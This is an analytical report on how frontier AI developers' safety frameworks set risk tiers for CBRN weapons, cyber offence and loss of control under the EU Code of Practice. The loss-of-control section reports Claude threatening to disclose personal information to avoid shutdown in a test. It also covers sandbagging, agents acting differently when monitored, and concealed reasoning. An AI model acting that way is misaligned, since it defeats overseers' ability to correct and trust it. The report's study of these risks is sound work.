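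The higher tiers fit the impact test less well. CB-2 concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, but a model reaches it by replacing specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit. It is therefore also a test of whether the model lowers barriers, though for a well-funded team rather than a novice. OpenAI's Critical tier includes a model that does all the work itself using connected laboratory equipment, which has little to do with uplift.

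Google DeepMind's level includes the expected harm as well as the help a model gives. This makes it closer to a statement about risk but harder to test before release, since the harm also depends on how many people want to cause it. A framework with a single level no longer satisfies Measure 4.1 once a model reaches that level.

None of these capability tiers is defined by a test score. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the same weakness. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe how to define a tier, and warns that its own descriptions do not always explain how to measure one. Anthropic is unusually open about the problem, writing in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

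### Which materials the tiers cover

The published tiers of Anthropic and OpenAI do not cover radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI lists these as an area for research, without a High or Critical threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy had CBRN thresholds. In March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states (Anthropic, 2026). Its current policy has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons.

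This focus seems reasonable because a nuclear weapon requires material that is hard to obtain and hide, and advice from a model does little to change that. In biology, lack of skill and knowledge is a larger part of the obstacle. Testing is also harder for nuclear weapons because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. The Code allows for this by including "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of test methods.

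Because the Code treats CBRN as one risk, its requirement for a tier that the model has not reached could, read literally, be met with a biological tier alone. But the definition covers all four types of material, and the Signatory has to find the whole risk acceptable. Without any criterion for nuclear or radiological risks, it would have no stated basis for that part of the decision.

Anthropic fills the gap with a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it introduced for a Californian law and "other regulatory requirements". The framework covers all four materials and has its own tiers. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. CB-1 and CB-2 are the best public guide to how Anthropic judges its models, but they may therefore not be the tiers it relies on when dealing with the AI Office.

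### A ceiling on answers

xAI's criterion concerns behaviour. With a set of biology and chemistry questions, some harmless and some restricted, the company checks how often its model answers the restricted ones. It accepts the risk for deployment if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20.

Compliance with this ceiling is easier to measure than any of the capability tiers in the table, but it shows only how well training and filters restrain the model. It does not indicate how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed them. A model with extensive knowledge of biology passes if it refuses 96% of the questions, while a model that knows almost nothing fails if it tries to answer them all, even if its answers are useless.

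It therefore does not fit Measure 4.1 on its own, and xAI, as a Signatory, needs a capability tier for CBRN risks as well. The company could build one from the benchmarks for dangerous knowledge named in its framework, and may already have done so in the version it gives the AI Office.

The ceiling would be useful as a second criterion because it specifies how well a safeguard has to work, but 1 in 20 may not be strict enough. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 phrasings of the same question would have a better than even chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse most questions every time but always answer a few, which the average could hide.

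### How companies have rated their models

In July 2025, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's test for High is whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it applied the rating and the matching safeguards as a precaution.

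Anthropic had taken a similar step in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, the model had not technically passed the threshold for stricter protection, but the company could not rule out that it might. The evidence in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) came from experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, virology tests and trials of how well people planned with it, among other methods. In one trial, people who wrote a plan with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

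Anthropic's rules at the time made this outcome more likely. In October 2024 the company had stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and begun to require a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. Without that case, it had to assume that the model might be dangerous.

The wording has since become firmer. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model Anthropic assessed under its rewritten policy of February 2026, had "likely crossed" CB-1, according to the online summary *CB Threat Models*. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 finding may still be partly precautionary, since MCNAIR's September review of another recent model, Claude Mythos 5.1, says that Anthropic "treats" several of its models as having this ability, which does not mean it has shown that they do.

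### What a precautionary rating does to a tier

Suppose tests put a model's ability between *L* and *U*, and a tier starts at *T*. If *L* is at or above *T*, the tests show that the model has reached the tier. If *U* is below *T*, they show that it has not. Otherwise the tests are inconclusive, and under a precautionary rating the company assumes the model has reached the tier. The company therefore acts whenever *U* ≥ *T*.

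This is compatible with the Code. It works like a safety margin between the best estimate of the model's ability and the highest plausible one. Signatories also recognise in a recital the importance of the precautionary principle where the data do not allow a complete assessment. For a risk that could kill very many people, acting too early usually does less harm than acting too late.

But the tier remains measurable only if the company has decided which results would rule it out. Otherwise, no test result can contradict the claim that "we cannot rule it out". Depending on how cautious it is, a company can then apply the tier to a weak model or withhold it from a strong one without breaking a rule.

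The rating also conveys less information, because OpenAI's High can mean either that a model clearly helps novices or that the company is unsure whether it does. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has little commercial reason to find out which, since a clear result would either change nothing or suggest that the safeguards had been unnecessary. It can then give later models the same rating without anyone having established when, or whether, a model reached the threshold.

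After a precautionary rating, the decision to release depends heavily on the safeguards. Anthropic's protections for CB-1 include classifiers, which are separate models that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that these classifiers had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious matter in the report. The number of chats is not evidence that anyone sought help with a weapon, and contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but the gap began with the first models that carried these safeguards. Anthropic's caution about the models' abilities did not reveal the gap, so a safety margin for CBRN risks also has to allow for filters that are not running.

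### A trial with novices

The best direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Both groups then attempted practical laboratory tasks that resembled parts of the work needed to create a biological threat.

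In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis in which they estimated that AI made participants about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

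The trial is good evidence against a very large effect. If mid-2025 models had turned most novices into competent laboratory workers, far more than four people in the AI group would have finished. The trial also shows the danger of relying on written tests. Opus 4 more than doubled people's scores for written plans, but a good plan is of limited use to someone who cannot do the laboratory work.

With so few successes, though, the trial could not detect a moderate effect. A standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the two groups' completion rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have needed more than 600 participants. The per-task estimate also leaves the overall effect uncertain. If three tasks in a row each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and the effects were independent, completing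 all three would become 2.7 times as likely. The ends of the interval for the per-task estimate give factors of 0.4 and 18.

The trial cannot show whether the precautionary ratings of 2025 were wrong. It used models from the same period and found no clear uplift, which makes it less likely that those models had reached the tier for novices. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how much uplift counts as "meaningful" or "significant" for its tier. If a doubling were enough, the trial would not settle whether the models had reached that tier.

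The trial is mainly useful as a baseline for newer models. Models have improved since mid-2025, and people may have become better at using them, so the lack of a clear effect then is weak evidence about Claude Opus 5.5. Better scores on written tests do not establish that laboratory work has improved either. Measuring the current effect would require repeating the trial with current models, which takes time. Hong and colleagues published their results more than half a year after the models they tested had come out. The Code considers 20 business days long enough for most evaluations, and a company that releases a new model every few months cannot wait for such a trial each time. It could, however, run one regularly and use the results to check whether its faster tests predict what people can do in practice.

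### Evidence for the expert tier

Anthropic counts CB-1 as reached, which leaves CB-2 as the unreached tier in its public policy. CB-2 is much harder to test because nobody can run a trial in which teams try to develop a new weapon, and novices' laboratory results are weak evidence about a team of specialists.

Anthropic has made the threshold more concrete in some respects. It describes a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. The model would replace specialists who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. The policy does not specify what test result would show that a model can replace one of them.

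According to MCNAIR's review, Anthropic used both automated tests and human experts to evaluate Mythos 5.1, but based its conclusion mostly on the experts' work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR could find dated from May 2026. Expert judgement is probably the better guide here, because an automated test can cover only parts of such a project. However, two groups of experts may reach different conclusions about the same model, and the Code requires evaluations that others can reproduce.

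Anthropic also changed the definition in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the new version covers only models that substitute for scarce experts and ignores other ways a model could help. The objection has some force, because a model that let existing specialists work five times as fast, without replacing any of them, could greatly increase the danger and still fall outside the definition. In practice the assessment seems broader, since MCNAIR describes it as also considering whether a model can "meaningfully accelerate" experts. If so, Anthropic could add acceleration to the definition.

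An error at this tier could affect the assessments of several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not go beyond the company's most capable model, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic has underestimated the model used as a reference, it may also underestimate the models compared with it.

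At CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its current protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on them. These measures are less strict than the description of the danger might suggest. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security that would probably have to match SL4, a demanding level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. It writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, because if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may lead development.

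That reasoning, like a marginal-risk clause, is hard to use under the Code. If a CB-2 model is acceptable only with the measures Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, the company would need those measures, or equally effective ones, before releasing such a model in the EU. If its more modest plan is enough, it would have to explain to the AI Office why it recommends much more for the rest of the industry.

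## Cyber offence

The Code's definition of cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks. As with CBRN weapons, the two tests are whether a model lowers barriers for malicious actors or increases the potential impact. The definition gives four examples of how a model could help: finding software flaws automatically, writing code that exploits them, using that code in an operation, and extending an attack to more targets. Unlike the CBRN definition, it does not mention accidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the Framework the company uses in the EU, repeats the definition almost word for word.

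The words "large-scale" and "sophisticated" both narrow the risk. A fraudulent email to a million people is large-scale but not sophisticated, while a clever break-in at one small firm is the reverse. Criminals can do plenty of harm by simple means, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* notes that even mid-tier models give them a meaningful advantage, for example in phishing and writing malware. Much of this help would probably not count as systemic under the AI Act, because weaker models can also provide it. The tiers that matter most for the Code start higher, where a model can do work that used to take a skilled team.

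### How OpenAI and METR define their tiers

The cyber tiers in OpenAI's EU framework largely match those in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. Both sets use the term "zero-day exploit", which means a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| EU framework | Preparedness Framework | What the model can do |
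|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | No equivalent | Gives no more help than public sources, or gives material help with known methods of attack |
| Tier 2 | High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| Tier 3 | Critical | Develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

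None of OpenAI's EU tiers contains a number, although the company calls them measurable. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a tier. Low scores can help rule a tier out, but high scores do not establish that the model has reached it, so OpenAI also looks at the work of human experts and outside evaluators before making what it calls a holistic judgement.

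The boundary between the two upper tiers, High and Critical, is especially hard to test. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* (December 2025) describes High as including models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which is already close to Critical. The tiers still differ in how many systems the model can break into, how serious the flaws are and whether a person has to help, and a single test score would not capture all three.

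The August 2025 version of METR's template instead bases its cyber tier on measured tasks. A model reaches the tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two companies using the same challenges should reach similar conclusions about the same model. But the challenges only approximate real attacks, and the tier depends on estimates of how long people would need. The 50% figure may also understate the risk, because an attacker can often try again. If attempts were independent, four would give a 94% chance of at least one success.

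Before developing a model in METR's tier, the company must be able to protect the model's parameters from theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use the advanced cyber functions. The public version of OpenAI's EU framework describes safeguards for all models together rather than by tier. The full version for the AI Office may be more specific, since Measure 1.1 requires a high-level description for each tier.

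OpenAI's two documents also differ on what counts as severe harm. In the Preparedness Framework, it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the EU framework, it means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An attack that cost $5 billion would therefore be severe only under the EU framework, yet the two documents define their top cyber tiers in almost the same words. Measure 4.1 requires OpenAI to justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, so it would need to explain why a threshold chosen with much larger harms in mind also works for smaller ones. Tier 2 may address the smaller harms because its safeguards apply earlier, but OpenAI does not make that argument in the public summary.

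### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would plan as though each new model could reach High under its Preparedness Framework. By September 2026, it had found that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached Critical. OpenAI explained its decisions using that framework, so the right-hand column below shows where each step would fit under the Code. What OpenAI told the AI Office is not public.

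| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Where it fits in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| February | Released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High as a precaution | Safety margin (Measure 4.1) |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls | Safety margin (4.1); acting when a risk may soon be unacceptable (4.2) |
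| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold | Proceeding with development only if the risks are acceptable (4.2) |
| 1 September | Found that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release | Applying the tiers and deciding on acceptance (4.1) |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with its most advanced cyber functions initially limited to a small group of testers | Restricting the release (4.2) |

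The first two steps follow the same logic as the precautionary ratings for biology, a practice OpenAI gives as an example of a safety margin in its EU framework. But the cyber rating did not stay precautionary for long. OpenAI could not rule out Critical in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and 25 days later it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level.

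One reason is that cyber skills are easier to test. A company can let a model attack software on its own machines and see whether the attack works, whereas nobody can responsibly do the same with a new pathogen. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

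In expert-led assessments, Astra then attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

Astra's success against a browser and an operating system is strong evidence that it can develop serious zero-day exploits. It is less clear that it can do so for "many" critical systems, which might include the software that runs hospitals or power stations. OpenAI's decision therefore relied on judgement, though its evidence was working attacks rather than written answers. If OpenAI was wrong, it was probably too cautious.

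It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own Preparedness Framework in August. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard". OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue under new controls and paused the rest. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI had defined stronger security requirements and started to implement them. This may have been enough, because the rule requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards and controls, but the framework does not define the Critical standard they must meet. Measure 4.2 of the Code has no equivalent rule for a particular tier.

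The release also contradicted a common understanding of Critical, which Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had described as the level at which models are unsafe to release. OpenAI's rules never ruled out a release because of a model's tier alone, and the Code doesn't either. Henna Virkkunen seemed to favour a stricter standard in October 2026. According to Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*, she said she does not think a system should go on the market if its company claims it is very dangerous, and suggested that such claims can be a form of marketing. Her remark was a political opinion, and the Code contains no such rule.

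Whether Astra's release was acceptable therefore depends on its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further safeguards, including classifiers and closer monitoring of high-risk users, are meant to catch requests the model does not refuse. *Path to Astra* gives no combined failure rate for all the layers and no rate at which OpenAI would have held the model back. OpenAI also protects against the possibility that the model attacks someone on its own initiative, a risk closer to loss of control.

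The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has also begun to test the model. By 10 September, a week after the release, it had access to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Benin Web TV's *IA : l'ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which cites Reuters. ENISA helps the EU and its member states withstand cyberattacks. It does not supervise providers under the Code, but the AI Office could use its results to check OpenAI's assessment.

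### Defenders need the same skills

A request to find security flaws in a program could come from the company that makes it or from an attacker, and a good answer would be the same for both. Refusing such requests therefore also denies help to defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

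OpenAI has responded by giving approved users more access than the public gets. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes the two levels of its access programme. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and covers tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red provides models specially trained for harder and riskier work, such as finding zero-day flaws and building complete attacks to test a system.

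The latest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, is a version of Astra that OpenAI also rates Critical. According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), organisations that want access must prove their identity and eligibility, explain what they want to do, and use managed devices, while individual researchers need an invitation and a physical security key.

The public version's safety depends mainly on how well the model and its filters recognise harmful requests, while the Red version's depends more on whether OpenAI has chosen trustworthy users and whether those users can protect their accounts. An attacker who took over an approved account could get past many of the public safeguards at once. A single risk estimate for "Astra" would hide this difference, but Measure 7.1 of the Code requires the Model Report to describe the different versions of a model, including how their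 risks and safeguards differ.

AI models' cyber capabilities also help defenders. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports, citing OpenAI's figures, that GPT-6 Cyber helped find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Attackers can no longer use a flaw once the developers fix it and users install the update.

The Code gives Signatories no explicit way to weigh such benefits against a risk. In a recital that Zacherl reproduces, they recognise the value of methods that reduce a risk while preserving useful abilities, and restricted access is arguably one of these. A Signatory could also include better defences in its estimate of how likely a successful attack is, which is legitimate as long as the defences actually improve. That takes time. An attacker can use a flaw on the day of finding it, while a hospital may take months to install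 the fix, and OpenAI lists outdated systems and inconsistent patching among the weaknesses that attackers exploit. Giving defenders access first provides some of that time before the wider release, so the length of the head start matters as much as who gets it.

### No public tier above Critical

Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's May 2026 EU framework has three cyber tiers, and Tier 3 is worded almost identically to Critical. If Astra is Critical, it has also reached Tier 3, the highest tier in the public framework.

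OpenAI does not appear to have added a tier since. In August it promised to develop the Preparedness Framework further to better reflect the abilities of future models, but Critical was still the highest level when GPT-6 Cyber came out in November, according to Atom Heart Magazine. OpenAI also said in a post about its EU framework that it would update that document as models develop, and its own rules require it to publish material updates within 30 days. A tier added in time for Astra's release on 3 September should therefore have become public by early October, but there seems to be no later version.

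That does not prove a breach of the Code, since the full Framework might contain another tier. If it does, OpenAI would have to explain why it did not treat such an important change as material, or why it left the change out of the summary.

OpenAI could also argue that the requirement applied when it wrote the framework, before Tier 3 had been reached, but the text of the Code makes this difficult to defend. Measure 4.1 refers to a tier that "the model" has not reached, and the Signatory has to make the decision for each model. Measure 1.3 also requires the Signatory to assess its Framework, looking 12 months ahead, when a model's capabilities have changed materially or are likely to. OpenAI knew on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and it had almost four weeks before the release to define a higher tier.

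Test results suggest that a cyber tier above Tier 3 would be meaningful, even though a model that can break into many hardened critical systems without help may already seem as dangerous as a tier can usefully describe. Atom Heart Magazine reports that GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 challenges in the FrontierCyber test. It could not beat the fully hardened targets and solved none of the 15 hardest cases. Astra solved 96, so both models failed about two-thirds of the challenges. A higher tier could begin at a set number of successes against fully hardened targets, which would also make it easier to measure than the present tiers.

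A model reaches Tier 3 if it can develop zero-day exploits in many systems or if it can plan and carry out entirely new kinds of attack. OpenAI's published evidence for Astra is mainly about the first condition. As another solution, OpenAI could create a new tier for models that meet both conditions, provided it could show that Astra does not already meet the second.

GPT-6 Cyber and Astra have the same rating, although GPT-6 Cyber solved all 11 scenarios at least once in a test by the security company Irregular, compared with 8 for Astra, and scored 48% against 42% on ExploitGym, another test of turning flaws into attacks. Because there is no higher tier, a much stronger successor would also get that rating, and the tiers alone would not require additional safeguards for it. OpenAI would still have to decide whether the risk was acceptable, but without having settled in advance what protection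 a stronger model needs. It would also have no higher tier for which to make the forecast that Measure 1.1 requires.

### What rapid progress means for the safety margin

Cyber scores can rise too quickly for a small fixed margin to be enough. On one capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into test systems and retrieve hidden text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. If a tier had started at 60%, adding a 10-point margin to GPT-5's score would have brought it to only 37%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have passed 60% three months later even without the margin.

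Long attacks can produce even sharper jumps, because a model has to get every step right. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated 32-step attack called "The Last Ones". OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 of 10. If every step is equally difficult and independent of the others, which is a simplification, a model with a chance *q* of getting one step right has a chance *q*³² of completing all 32. A completion rate of 20% then means that *q* is about 95.1%, and a rate of 70% means that it is about 98.9%. Under this assumption, an improvement of less than four percentage points per step is enough to raise the completion rate from 20% to 70%.

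Ten attempts are also very few. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56% for 2 successes in 10 attempts, and about 35% to 93% for 7. The newer model is probably better, but the results leave a lot of doubt about how much better. A margin for this test would have to cover both chance and progress. If it were set on the completion rate alone, it would need to be more than 30 percentage points just to cover chance.

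For a tier based on task length, it makes more sense to multiply than to add points. Suppose the longest task a company's best model can do with 50% reliability takes an expert *h* hours, and this length doubles every *d* months. After *t* months, the company can expect a length of *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*). METR's tier starts at eight hours. If the doubling time is four months, a company that wants to be ready six months ahead would have to act once its best model can do tasks of about 2.8 hours. If the doubling time is eight months, it could wait until about 4.8 hours. When to act therefore depends heavily on the estimated doubling time, which is uncertain.

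This calculation applies to a company's future models, each of which will be assessed separately before release. A model already on the market does not double its abilities every few months by itself, but its safety margin still has to allow for some later improvement. OpenAI accepts this principle in its EU framework, where it treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The trend across models matters more for the duty in Measure 4.2 to act on foreseeable risks, because safeguards such as isolated test environments take weeks or months to build.

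Progress at this speed also weakens the Code's rule that a company must define at least one risk tier its models have not reached. In February 2026, OpenAI had one cyber tier above its released models, which was enough to meet the rule. Six months later, it could no longer rule out that a new model had reached that tier. The whole change could have happened between two routine yearly reviews of the Framework, although the Code requires an earlier review when capabilities change materially. A company whose models can pass through a tier between reviews needs at least two unreached tiers, with safeguards for both worked out in advance, if it wants one to remain when its next model is ready.

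## Loss of control

The Code defines loss of control as the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The model itself may cause the harm, and the danger depends on what it tends to do as well as what it can do. The risk therefore does not fit easily into a procedure that sorts models by capability.

### What the definition covers

People can lose the ability to direct a model without losing the ability to modify it or shut it down. This happens when an AI agent pursues the wrong goal but still stops on command. If a model copies itself to a server its developer cannot reach, the developer also loses the ability to modify it or shut it down. The definition also includes the word "reliably", and a shutdown command that works nine times out of ten would not be reliable.

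The definition of loss of control sets no minimum level of damage, whereas the definition of cyber offence covers only large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Read literally, the loss of control definition would include a chatbot that ignores an instruction to stop. The AI Act's general definition of systemic risk excludes such trivial cases, but the provider still has to decide when a failure of control is serious enough to count.

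According to Appendix 1.4, which Zacherl reproduces, the risk may emerge from eight sources. Four are capabilities of a model, namely reasoning about itself, copying itself, improving itself, and creating and improving other AI systems. Three are propensities, namely misalignment, power-seeking and resistance to changes in its goals. The Code lists the eighth, deception, as both a capability and a propensity.

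The harm can also begin before a model reaches any customer. AI companies use new models internally to write code, run experiments and check other models, and the Model Report must describe these uses. However, the only fixed deadline the Code sets for a first full assessment is the model's release, so a provider can rely on lighter tests until then.

A model may distort its own assessment by detecting a test and deliberately doing worse, which researchers call "sandbagging". The Code's glossary counts this as deception, and Appendix 3.2 requires test methods that minimise it. A model that hid its knowledge of biology would also distort the CBRN assessment, but for loss of control the hiding is itself part of the risk.

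### Capability and propensity

The expected number of serious incidents is roughly *N* × *a* × *s*, where *N* is the number of occasions on which a model could act against its developer's wishes, *a* is the chance that it tries and *s* is the chance that it succeeds. A capability tier limits *s*. If a model is too weak to get past basic monitoring, *s* is close to zero and the model's tendencies hardly matter. As models improve, *s* rises and the expected number of incidents depends more on *a*.

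Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each have a million such occasions a year and a 10% chance of success when they try. One tries once in 10 million occasions, the other once in 10,000. The first would cause 0.01 incidents a year and the second ten, yet both belong in the same capability tier.

Some dangerous behaviour also needs very little capability. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the AI Act, describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude access to the emails of a simulated company. The emails showed that managers planned to shut Claude down, and Claude threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Any model that can read and write emails could make such a threat, so the important finding is that Claude did so under the conditions Anthropic had set up to test it.

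The Code lets propensities supplement a capability tier but not replace it. This is sensible because rare behaviour is very hard to measure. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of bad behaviour is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. A provider would need about 30 million clean runs to show that the rate was below 1 in 10 million.

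The runs would also have to resemble real use. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. New tools, prompts or training can also change behaviour. Although capability tests have weaknesses too, success in one proves that a model has the ability, while good behaviour in a test proves much less about what the model will do later.

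A provider that wants to write sensible criteria can therefore do so by adding propensities to its tiers. But Measure 4.1 makes this optional (tiers "may" incorporate propensities), so a Framework could consist entirely of capability tiers and still meet the conditions for tiers. The duty to estimate the probability of harm narrows this gap, because estimating how likely sabotage is requires some assumption about how often the model would attempt it. However, the provider need not state in advance what rate of attempts it would accept.

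Providers could address this problem by letting a model's capability determine how much evidence about its behaviour they need. Anthropic does something like this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The threshold covers systems that are heavily relied on, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A system crosses it if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models used extensively inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with evidence about their own safety.

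Anthropic recommends that, above the threshold, a developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument can rely on the systems' limited abilities. Later it would probably need restricted access, close monitoring and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. This order is sensible, but the strength of an argument is hard to measure. Anthropic expects to follow this industry-wide recommendation but does not guarantee that it will, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

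METR's template is more specific. In the November 2025 version, a model reaches the sabotage tier if it shows one of several signs. Some are capabilities, such as completing, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person more than eight hours. Other signs concern the model's reasoning, such as indications that its written reasoning conceals information, or a new design that makes its reasoning hard to monitor. Although these are not capabilities, the tier probably still satisfies Measure 4.1, because METR defines it by the model's ability to sabotage a company's critical safety processes. The signs about reasoning are useful because a developer that cannot trust the written reasoning loses one of its best ways of finding out what the model is doing.

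### What companies measure instead

Most of the large companies' published criteria measure something related to loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on how much a model speeds up AI research.

| Company and document | Criterion | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | **High:** helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. **Critical:** fully automates AI research, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | Whether the model obeys |
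| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Can replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace | A model that deceives its developer without speeding up research; the separate misalignment threshold covers this |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | **AI research:** substantially speeds up progress, or automates a research team. **Misalignment:** understands its situation and evades oversight well enough to undermine human control | How often the model would try |
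| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Lies in fewer than half the cases on MASK, an honesty test | What the model can do, and disobedience that involves no lie |

Some of these documents have or may have changed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework to 22 September 2025. Future AGI (2026), a software vendor, dates the same version to 17 April 2026 and mentions new "Tracked Capability Levels" that provide earlier warning. The April date is probably that of a later revision. Other documents may matter more to the AI Office. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has its own tiers for sabotage and loss of control, and OpenAI has a separate framework for the EU.

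Faster AI research is a plausible warning sign of loss of control. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, people would have less time to check each model, and the systems would have more chances to interfere. The Code names the autonomous creation of AI models as a source of the risk. But research speed does not show whether a model obeys its developer, since a model could double the pace of research while doing exactly what its developer wanted, and a much less useful one could disobey.

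Anthropic's test for a doubling also shows how hard it is to measure the pace of research. Anthropic clarified the test in version 3.1 of its policy because the earlier wording could have meant a doubling of either progress or researchers' productivity. A doubling now means as much progress in one year as would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together increase "effective" scale ninefold in a normal year. At double the pace, the increase would be 81-fold. Over three months, scale would increase by a factor of 3 instead of about 1.7.

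The company would have to detect this difference from test scores. The new pace must be double the pace the company would otherwise expect, and also double the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations developed without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, rather than more staff or computing power. A company that waited to observe all this would recognise the acceleration only after it had begun. Anthropic reduces this delay by also counting a doubling that it expects.

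A model reaches METR's AI research tier if it speeds up development as much as doubling every researcher's speed would. Progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' speed would probably less than double progress. METR's criterion would then be easier to reach than Anthropic's, which also refers to a factor of two. Alternatively, a model can reach the tier by completing machine-learning projects of a given length with a 50% success rate. The template set this length at eight hours in its August 2025 version and 40 hours in its November version, so a model could have reached the tier under the first version but not the second.

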